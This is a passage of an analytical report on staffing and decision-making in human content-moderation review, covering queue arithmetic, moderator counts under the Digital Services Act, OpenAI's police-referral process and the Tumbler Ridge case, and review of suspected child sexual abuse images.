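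In one of these simulations, Makhijani and colleagues tested a plan to move a queue from review centres in India and the Philippines to one in Texas, without changing the size of the Texas team.

| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Average turnaround time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

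The work grew by only 3%, but turnaround increased sevenfold, from about three minutes to 22, as the team's spare time fell from 59 hours to 7. The simple formula predicts a wait about nine times as long, which is fairly close for such a crude model. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact times, because the turnaround times come from the simulation and the paper's numbers may be disguised.

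A platform may need emergency reviewers who have little to do most of the time. A week has 168 hours and a full-time reviewer works about 40 of them, so keeping one suicide specialist on duty around the clock takes at least five people, even if only three cases arrive each night.

### What Twitter's reviewers could have caught

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a platform has enough reviewers, because they see neither the queue nor the cases that never entered it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) got around this by labelling posts themselves and later checking what had happened to them. From all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on Twitter, now X, during 24 hours in September 2022, they sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers judged each tweet by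 Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which comes to roughly 225,000 a day in total, about 11,000 of them violent.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter probably removed less than the other 20%, because that figure also includes tweets that users deleted themselves, which the data don't separate out. The removal rate was 8.6% counting only suspended accounts, which were certainly Twitter's doing.

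Twitter did act on other kinds of content. After accounting for differences between tweets and their authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was not distinguishable from zero. Violent tweets disappeared no more often than other hateful ones, and the hateful tweets with the most likes, replies and shares seem to have disappeared least often. The audit found no sign that Twitter prioritized severity or reach, the factors platforms now say they rank by, though hateful tweets are so rare that it could have missed moderate differences in how Twitter treated them.

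Elon Musk took over Twitter about a month into the five-month period. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mostly to the earlier team, which was still in place during that first month and left even obvious calls for violence online.

They then asked whether better moderation was possible. No classifier they tested could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, had the same problem. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, and half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. This makes the classifiers useful for filling a review queue, even though they shouldn't remove tweets on their own.

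Users posted roughly 98 million original tweets in the eight languages that day, so the top 3.2% contains about three million. Tonneau and colleagues assume that three reviewers judge each tweet independently and that each reviewer judges 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day. At that rate, reading the three million tweets in a day would take nearly 12,000 reviewers, and half of the hateful tweets would not be among them. With one reviewer per tweet, it would take just under 4,000.

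The simulation needs fewer people because it ranks tweets by early engagement as well as predicted hatefulness, so reviewers see the hateful tweets with the largest audiences first. It uses the moderator numbers the company reported in October 2023 and assumes that 31% of moderators work on hate speech, which was that topic's share of manual decisions in 2024. With this staffing, review would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which the company reported moderator numbers.

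Some of these assumptions make the result look worse than it might be in practice. Platforms probably don't use three reviewers for every tweet, and the company had cut staff between the day of the tweets and the 2023 report. Other assumptions make the result look better. The simulation treats hateful tweets that reach reviewers as moderated soon after posting, although the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful. It also measures success by engagement in the first ten minutes, which is one of the numbers it uses to rank the tweets, whereas a real platform has to predict which tweets people will see later.

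About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result, because it has more tweets and its classifiers work less well. At the reported staffing, review would have made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but hardly any in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. They assume a wage of $20 an hour, which they adjust for purchasing power for languages other than English.

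| Content covered | Annual cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Maximum fine used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $66 million | 10% of worldwide turnover (UK) |
| German | about $21 million | €50 million (Germany, under a law since largely replaced) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million | 10% of worldwide turnover (UK) |

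Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. This is convincing for English and German, but less so for all eight languages together, where the cost of reviewers was not significantly below the maximum fine. A company also compares that cost with the fine it expects to pay, which may be far lower than the maximum. A one-in-ten chance of a €50 million fine costs €5 million on average, much less than the $21 million for German reviewers. Germany had threatened such fines since 2017, yet hateful tweets in German disappeared no more often than those in other languages. They suggest this may be because regulators had fined companies for reporting and procedural failures instead of failures to remove content.

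### How many moderators platforms report

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). These reports can show how many Estonian-speaking moderators a platform has, but not how many cases they judge each day.

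The decline in moderators is clearest at TikTok, which reported 6,354 for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a cut of 41%, according to Social Media Today. Most of the cut came before 2026, and TikTok added 64 moderators in the latest six months. It now has about one moderator for every 50,000 EU users, and software made 94.1% of its removals without human review. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had already reduced its English, French and German teams while adding moderators not assigned to a language. At that time it had six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish.

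The table compares X's and Meta's moderators by language. X's figures come from its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 and count each moderator under their primary language. The other figures come from a table published by INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, and are apparently Meta's for 2024 or 2025.

| Language | X | Meta (apparently) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | 212 |
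| Spanish | 15 | 3,110 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 2,088 |
| German | 69 | 470 |
| French | 67 | 630 |
| Italian | 1 | 427 |
| Polish | 0 | 112 |
| Estonian | 0 | 6 |
| Latvian | 0 | 4 |
| Maltese | 0 | 1 |

The English row doesn't mean that X had five times as much English review as Meta. Trujillo and colleagues explain that in the reports for the second half of 2025, Meta described all its moderators as proficient in English, and 4% worked only in English. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also review posts from outside the EU, which helps explain their large numbers. Platforms may count a moderator once for each language they speak. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do, and X reported more English speakers than it had moderators.

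One Maltese speaker who works 40 hours a week leaves more than three quarters of the week uncovered, so a threat posted in Maltese on a Friday night may have to wait until Monday. X's only Polish-speaking moderator spoke it as a second language. About 16 million of X's EU users, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language, The Media Leader reports, citing a study of transparency reports from 2023 and 2024. The figure was 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. The same study, *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, also found that, relative to the amount of content in each language, languages spoken mainly in the Global South had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X.

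Meta's recent figures, such as its plan to automate about 90% of review requests for some types of content, refer to requests, not staff, and the share of requests automated can differ greatly from the share of reviewers no longer needed. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 cases take 20 seconds each and the other 100 take five minutes each. Automating all 900 easy cases removes 90% of the requests but only 38% of the work. If a company still cut its reviewers by 90%, those remaining would have 48 seconds for each five-minute case.

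### Specialists and outside contractors

Reviewers also differ in skill, which a headcount doesn't show. If no available reviewer has the skills a case needs, such as the language, Facebook's system moves the case to another queue. Makhijani and colleagues wanted to go further and match each case with reviewers who had judged similar cases well, but a case can then be left waiting for the right reviewer while others are free.

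X says that a team with several tiers reviews reports of illegal content. A moderator first checks the post against X's own rules and then, if it doesn't break them, against local law. If the post is not manifestly illegal, the moderator can ask for a second or third opinion or escalate the case to a policy or legal specialist, who can take it to the company's lawyers. X says that it hires people with backgrounds in fields such as law and psychology. But its staff tables give only languages and years of experience, so they don't show whether a clinician is on duty when somebody threatens suicide, or whether anybody has worked in child protection.

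Specialist teams are small, so they are easy to overload. Suppose 100 moderators each judge 500 cases a day and escalate 1% of them. The specialists then get 500 cases a day, which take 125 hours at 15 minutes each. If specialists spend 80% of an eight-hour day on cases, the team needs about 20 people. If the moderators become slightly less confident and escalate 1.25%, the specialists have no spare time left, and the most serious cases have to wait.

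Outside contractors often employ much of the first tier. X uses both its own employees and contractors' staff, and trains them with the same materials. New moderators take classes, then judge live cases under supervision and receive same-day coaching on every mistake. However, X's quality assurance team is part of the contractor's team. A contractor that checks its own work has a reason to find few mistakes, especially if its contract depends on accuracy. X could test these checks by having its own specialists do blind reviews of a sample.

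### What a quota leaves time for

Some of Facebook's cases took reviewers a few seconds and others many minutes. Under a quota of cases per hour, reviewers have to make up the time they spend on long cases by spending less time on short ones.

Agreeing with the software is usually quicker than checking it. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read a post and accept the recommendation, but three minutes to question it, because she has to open the conversation around the post, consult the policy and write down a reason.

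| Quota, cases per hour | Average time per case | Most recommendations she can question |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 seconds | 15 (25%) |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 7 (6%) |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 0 |

If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, a quota of 120 means that the reviewer can't correct them all, even if she knew in advance which ones they were. She would also have to question many correct recommendations to find the mistakes. At 180 cases an hour her approval is a formality, however skilled and conscientious she is. The quota has this effect even if a heavy workload doesn't change how much she trusts the software.

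How a company measures working time can add to the pressure. Makhijani and colleagues mention that a lack of mouse or keyboard activity can roughly indicate that a reviewer is inactive. A reviewer who reads a long message carefully without touching the mouse might then look idle, while one who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds looks productive. A platform that wants reviewers to question recommendations could instead set a separate quota for each type of case and not count escalated cases against it.

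### The reviewers' own health

Some reviewers spend whole shifts looking at violence and abuse. X requires its content reviewers to attend sessions on resilience, self-care and vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from exposure to others' suffering. It also offers individual and group sessions with mental health professionals. These measures may well help, but the fact that X provides them doesn't show whether they prevent illness.

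A survey of current moderators can understate the harm, because those who suffered most may already have left. In X's staff table, 422 people, or about a third, had been in their role for less than a year. Many of their predecessors may have quit, but X may also have hired or reassigned people for other reasons. A better study would follow moderators from their first day until after they leave, and compare those who review violence with those who review spam. A platform could test a protective measure, such as blurring images until the reviewer unblurs them, by giving it to a random half of the team. The test should measure accuracy as well as distress, because blurring may hide the detail that decides a case.

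Replacing some reviewers with AI could help or harm those who remain. Meta's plan to automate repetitive reviews of graphic content should spare people some of the worst images. But if software mainly takes over the harmless and obvious cases, the remaining reviewers will see a higher share of distressing ones.

Giving reviewers more time to recover also requires more reviewers. Suppose a team works on cases for 48 minutes of every hour, and the platform adds a ten-minute break each hour without hiring anyone. The reviewers now have 48 minutes of work to do in 50 minutes, so utilisation rises from 80% to 96%. According to the simple formula, the average wait rises from four review lengths to 24. To keep utilisation at 80%, the platform would need 20% more reviewers.

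## Reviewing threats of violence and suicide risk

Cases involving threats of violence or suicide risk usually need their own emergency queue. Somebody may act within hours of writing a message, so waiting the time it takes to complete 24 reviews, which would be a nuisance in a spam queue, could result in a death.

The evidence is also different. Nobody else reads a user's conversation with a chatbot, and the reviewer can't ask the user what they meant, so she has to judge from the text alone whether they are planning a crime, writing a novel or venting.

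A reviewer's decision may have effects outside the platform, such as a police visit or a message telling a mother that her son may be suicidal.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack. The software catches 99% of such users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. Among a million users, it will almost certainly flag the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. So even though the software sounds nearly perfect, a user it flags has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the police visited everyone it flagged, they would visit about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

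The table shows how 100 million users move through this software and two stages of human review. The reviewer and the specialist each recognise 90% of the dangerous users they see. The reviewer wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless users, and the specialist wrongly passes on 5% because the remaining cases are harder.

| Stage | Dangerous users passed on | Harmless users passed on | Share who are dangerous | Dangerous users missed so far |
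|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reviewer | 89 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| Specialist | 80 | 50 | 62% | 20 |

The software's flags are almost useless on their own, but after human review, more than half of those that remain are correct. However, the software missed only one of the 100 dangerous users, and the reviewers missed another 19. An extra review stage can only remove cases, so it cannot catch a user whom the software failed to flag.

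The table assumes that the reviewer and the specialist make mistakes independently. But a realistic short story about a shooting that fools the reviewer will probably fool the specialist too, since both read the same text. The work also gives the reviewer little practice with real cases. At 100 flagged users a day, she sees a dangerous one about once every two weeks, and if she dismissed every case unread, she would be right 99.9% of the time. She rarely finds out when she was wrong. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have meant to do anything.

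Messages about suicide are much more common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal intent, according to Press.lv's *OpenAI раскрыла долю пользователей с признаками психоза и суицидальных мыслей*. Software with the same error rates as before would correctly flag 1,485 of those 1,500 users and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so 60% of its flags would be right.

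The main difficulty here is volume. For every 100 million weekly users, 150,000 people a week would need a review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a week, which is the work of about 780 full-time reviewers who spend 80% of their time on cases. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so it would need several times as many reviewers. Most of the people flagged will not attempt suicide that day, and the reviewers would have to find the few who might.

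### From a flag to the police

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews threats to other people in several stages. Software, including classifiers and reasoning models, scans what users write and do for signs of danger. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation and the messages around it, and check for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. Escalated cases get a longer investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

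A police referral therefore comes only after people have read the conversation. Milder measures need less human involvement. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). This division fits the cost rule, because a novelist whose chat ends by mistake can open another one.

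OpenAI did not state in its April post how quickly a reviewer must open a flagged conversation, or who makes the final decision to call the police. Brian Fishman, who heads its policy on strategic risks, spoke about that decision in November at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. He said that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to *Southport Inquiry* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

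### When the user is the person at risk

In November 2017, years before chatbots became popular, Facebook announced that it would use software everywhere except the EU to find posts and live videos in which somebody might be considering suicide. The software also used friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?", as a signal. Trained reviewers read the flagged posts and could send the user information about support or ask the emergency services to check on them. A year later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in twelve months. He didn't say how many of them had been in danger, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the reviewers were.

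A chatbot company can't use comments from worried friends to identify users at risk. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI treated self-harm and threats to others differently in 2025. If a user planned to hurt somebody else, a reviewer could report the user to the police. If a user wanted to hurt herself, OpenAI relied on ChatGPT to acknowledge her feelings and direct her to help, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. That December, Anthropic also described an automatic response for its chatbot Claude, in which a classifier triggers a banner with crisis helplines.

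An automatic response makes sense as a first step, as it did for the fourteen-year-old who had taken pills. Not involving the police also has an advantage, because a suicidal user who expects them at her door may stop telling anyone how she feels. But a helpline number doesn't help a user who ignores it, and someone else may then have to act.

OpenAI has since added human review for teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's may get an alert if the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. When OpenAI introduced these controls in September 2025, it said it might also notify the police in some cases, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Since July 2026, parents have also received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence.

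In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The late alerts could be due to a backlog of cases waiting for review or to software that flags conversations too late. Published turnaround times would help distinguish between the two.

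OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could be notified when the user might need support. It mentioned human reviewers in connection with parents' alerts but did not specify whether a person would check a notification before it went to a trusted contact. Skipping the check would save time, and a mistaken message to a friend the user has chosen is less harmful than a mistaken police visit. But the message could still disclose the user's state of mind to a former partner they forgot to remove as a contact.

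### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her eleven-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

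OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the decision not to call the police. How it reached that decision is less certain. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the police because they saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold for alerting the police because nothing pointed to an imminent attack.

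After the ban, Van Rootselaar soon moved to another ChatGPT account and continued discussing mass shootings there, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which reviewed material from her chat history. OpenAI says it found this account only after the police identified her as the killer.

Sixteen days after the killings, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would now refer the June account to the police (quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats*, 2026). O'Leary said outside experts had helped OpenAI revise its criteria to better account for users who don't mention a target, means or time, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for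 the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares ChatGPT to a therapist and relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and asked a federal judge to dismiss all the suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots.

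### What went wrong

Detection worked for the June account, when the software picked out one user among hundreds of millions and people read what she had written. OpenAI then failed for months to connect her with the account she opened after the ban. It had banned her without telling anyone, which deprived her of almost nothing and left OpenAI unable to observe her as it had before.

Little evidence suggests that a lack of reviewers was the problem. If a dozen employees discussed the case, the company had enough staff to review it. The public evidence doesn't show how long it took for someone to read the conversations, but a delay of a day or two in June would hardly have mattered for an attack in February.

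The standard seems a more likely cause. "Credible and imminent" combines two tests, and a case can meet only one of them. In June, Van Rootselaar was eight months away from her attack, so even a reviewer who correctly believed she would kill people might have concluded that the danger wasn't imminent. OpenAI still uses both words, but if a user no longer has to mention a time, reviewers can treat a danger as imminent on much weaker evidence than before.

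OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account also deserves some caution, because the company already knew what the user had gone on to do. A better test would mix the June conversations with a hundred similar ones from users who hurt nobody, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which they would refer. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI declined to give the chat history to British Columbia's government. The company has also asked the court to keep it sealed. Until the chat history is released, outsiders can't judge whether the original decision was reasonable under the old standard.

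According to Mint, OpenAI employees discussed another teenager at a meeting in the summer of 2025. A boy in Texas had used ChatGPT for hours at a time to role-play shooting his classmates, and had uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him either, and as far as the employees know, he has not hurt anyone. A reporting standard loose enough to cover Van Rootselaar would very probably have covered the boy too. That might have been a good thing, since someone should arguably visit a boy with a gun and a map of his school even if he never fires a shot.

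Who had the authority to decide may have mattered as much as the standard. If the Journal's account is right, superiors overruled some employees who had read the messages and wanted to call the police. Fishman's testimony that the legal team makes the judgement calls fits this account but doesn't confirm it. A senior veto works like the specialist stage in the table, which prevents 950 pointless referrals but also screens out nine dangerous users. The veto is harder to defend if those who hold it know less about violence than the people they overrule, or worry more about the company's legal position than about the potential victims. There is no public evidence that legal worries decided this case.

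OpenAI may also have missed a chance after June. According to AFP, OpenAI dated some of its policy changes to "several months" before the letter. If the new criteria were already in use before the killings, a second look at recent bans could have brought the June account back to a reviewer. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to take a second look at every message it had flagged in the past year. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it should probably re-review the cases that fell just short of the old one.

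A referral might not have prevented the attack. *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (Jones and Acharya, 2026) reports that the police already knew Van Rootselaar had mental health problems, and that they had removed guns from her home and later returned them. But with a referral, the police could have combined the messages with what they knew about the guns, whereas an OpenAI reviewer had only the messages.

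### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

Before these changes, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint. In a post of 30 October 2026, the company said it had made over 200 referrals between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, which is more than 26 times the top of the earlier range. The older figure comes from unnamed sources and the newer one from OpenAI, so they may not measure exactly the same thing.

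OpenAI received 309 requests for user data from police and other government bodies in the second half of 2025, an average of about 155 per quarter. Ten were emergency requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was contacting the police on its own initiative more often than governments had requested data in that period.

Even so, 200 referrals among hundreds of millions of users is at most about one per million users per quarter. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of flagged conversations, the countries involved or the number of arrests. Without these details, it is unclear whether the increase means reviewers are catching more dangerous users, reporting more harmless ones, or both.

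OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and at least one has led to a criminal sentence. A 25-year-old man described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. The software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and OpenAI informed the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning firearms, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which relays the German newspaper Bild. The user named his target, so the case would probably have met a strict referral standard too.

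OpenAI cites a more doubtful case from Brazil. According to Rijo, a farmer was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and after his release he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI passed on only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or had treated the exchange as fiction. Both reviewers and police need the whole conversation to make a decision.

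OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of cases at each stage, as in the table above, and the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger.

### Too many referrals or too few

At the meeting in 2025, OpenAI's investigators wanted to call the police much more often, while its legal team argued for more privacy. The company pointed out that police who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Such a visit could be especially harmful to someone who is already suicidal.

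A lower threshold also affects people who are never reported. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sees little difference between monitoring chatbot conversations and monitoring email, and few people would want Google to read their email and report on it. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warns that compulsory reporting would add to existing concerns about surveillance. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes both. Both object mainly to laws that would force companies to report disturbing but legal messages. Their argument is weaker against a voluntary referral made after several people have read a conversation and found a serious threat.

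Failing to report a dangerous user does much more harm in each case than reporting a harmless one, but it affects far fewer people. If OpenAI dropped the specialist stage from the earlier example and referred everyone whom the first reviewer passed on, the police would hear about 89 dangerous users instead of 80, and about 1,000 harmless ones instead of 50. For each additional dangerous user reported, the police would make more than 100 additional visits to harmless people.

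The right threshold for referring a user to the police depends partly on what the police do next. Many people would accept 100 awkward conversations on the doorstep to prevent a school shooting, but they might not accept 100 armed raids, or 100 people held for 54 days. A company that refers users in many countries has little control over how the police respond, but it can pass on the full conversation, explain how sure its reviewers were, and ask the police what they found.

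## Reviewing suspected images of child sexual abuse

OpenAI largely decides for itself which threats to report to the police, but US law determines when it must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) explains that companies don't have to search for such images, but must report any apparent violation they learn of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police through its CyberTipline. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine, while one that reports too much is liable only for misconduct such as recklessness. Companies therefore have a legal reason to report when in doubt, and a reviewer's approval of a report may start a criminal investigation.

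### Known images and new ones

Software finds known images by turning each upload into a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, and comparing it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as abusive. An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which change little if the altered image looks much the same.

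According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Most of the human judgement in matching therefore happens before the upload, and a reviewer who opens an exact copy can only repeat an earlier decision. But a mistake on the list could lead to false reports from every company that uses it.

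Classifiers analyze an image's appearance, so they can find images that nobody has reported before, including AI-generated ones. New images are especially important because they may show a child whose abuse is still going on. But no person has reviewed these images yet, and their appearance may not reveal whether someone is 17 or 19, or why a parent photographed a naked toddler. New images therefore need human confirmation much more than exact copies of known ones do.

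### OpenAI's classifier

Until recently, outsiders knew very little about how accurate such classifiers were. François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that organisations routinely gave up on child safety tools because they couldn't evaluate them. A model card is a short document describing a model's intended use, performance and limits.

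On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for CSAM images, free to vetted organisations, along with a model card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers. The model card covers performance by demographic group, tests by partners and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

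OpenAI's new image classifier gives each image a risk score, which reviewers can use to decide which images to examine first (Kumari, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*). After comparing the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that reviewers would get 48% fewer flagged images and still find about as many abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Images the classifier flagged were also about twice as likely to be abusive as those the existing tool flagged.

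The doubling follows from the other two results. If the old tool flags 1,000 images and 100 are abusive, reviewers find abuse in 10% of them. The new tool flags 520 images, of which 100 are still abusive, so the share rises to 19%. The share rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, whatever it was before.

UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report from The Hill, reports instead that the classifier *falsely* flags 48% fewer images. The table uses hypothetical starting figures to show how much this difference matters.

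| Old tool | New tool, 48% fewer flags in total | New tool, 48% fewer false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flags, 10% abusive | 520 flags, 19% abusive | 568 flags, 18% abusive |
| 250 flags, 40% abusive | 130 flags, 77% abusive | 178 flags, 56% abusive |

If most of the old tool's flags were wrong, the two versions are nearly equivalent. The first is probably right, because it always gives a doubling and also appears in the other accounts.

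A doubling can still leave most flags wrong, as in the first row. Even if the classifier finds about as many abusive images as the old tool, it may not find most of them, because both tools may miss the same ones. Reviewers wouldn't notice the missed images, because OpenAI's experts look at possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, according to the company's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*.

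Early partners tested the classifier on their own material. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results aren't comparable because fal's figure measures precision, invideo's depends on its rules for bans, and SafetyKit's measures recall.

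The result from fal is the best argument for human review. If the company had automatically reported every high-confidence flag, up to 28 of every 100 reports would have described an image as new abuse material when fal's own reviewers disagreed. Some of those images may have been known abuse material, not new, but other reports could have led the police to an innocent person.

OpenAI says that people must still review the classifier's results, and it won't give the tool to individual developers who lack training in this kind of review. An organisation gets access only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers a free program, Coop, that lets organisations do both. A company that meets these conditions can review images, but its reviewers may still not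 look carefully.

### When nobody at the company has looked

In the United States, whether an employee opened a file also affects what the police may do with it. In June 2015, Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email with images that its employees had earlier classified as child pornography. Google reported them automatically, and neither Google nor NCMEC opened them. An agent in San Diego then opened them without a warrant and used descriptions of the images to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers found a thumb drive with thousands of abuse images, and a court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

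In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the conviction. The US constitution generally requires the police, but not private companies, to get a warrant for a search. The police may repeat a company's search without a warrant, but they need one to go beyond it. Google had only compared hashes, so the agent went beyond its search by looking at the pictures and learning what they showed.

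The lower court had found a "virtual certainty" that Wilson's files were identical to ones a Google employee had seen, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021). The Ninth Circuit held that the government hadn't proved this, since Google had barely explained how the matching worked in its two-page statement. Even a perfect match wouldn't have justified the warrantless search, because the employee had looked at someone else's copy, which didn't end Wilson's right to privacy in his own.

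Other courts disagree. A California appeals court had approved the search of the same four images in 2020. The Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth, in *United States v. Miller* (2020), also allowed the police to open matched files without a warrant, broadly because the police learned almost nothing new by doing so. The Second Circuit later sided with the Ninth on this point in *United States v. Maher*, but it also thought that a hash match "may well have established probable cause for a warrant".

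In some states, if no person reviewed a reported image before it reached the police, they must apply to a judge for a warrant before they can look at it. That delay can matter if a child is in danger. A classifier's flag on a new image would probably be a weaker basis for a warrant than a hash match, because no person has ever confirmed that a copy of the new image shows abuse.

However, review by an employee can also weaken the user's legal protection. In Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*, Wilson's lawyer says that opening a file reveals much more private information than a hash match does. Once an employee has opened a file, the police can usually open it without a warrant. If she wrongly confirms the software's flag, the user loses the protection of a warrant requirement that he would have had if she hadn't looked.

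### Two fathers and their doctors

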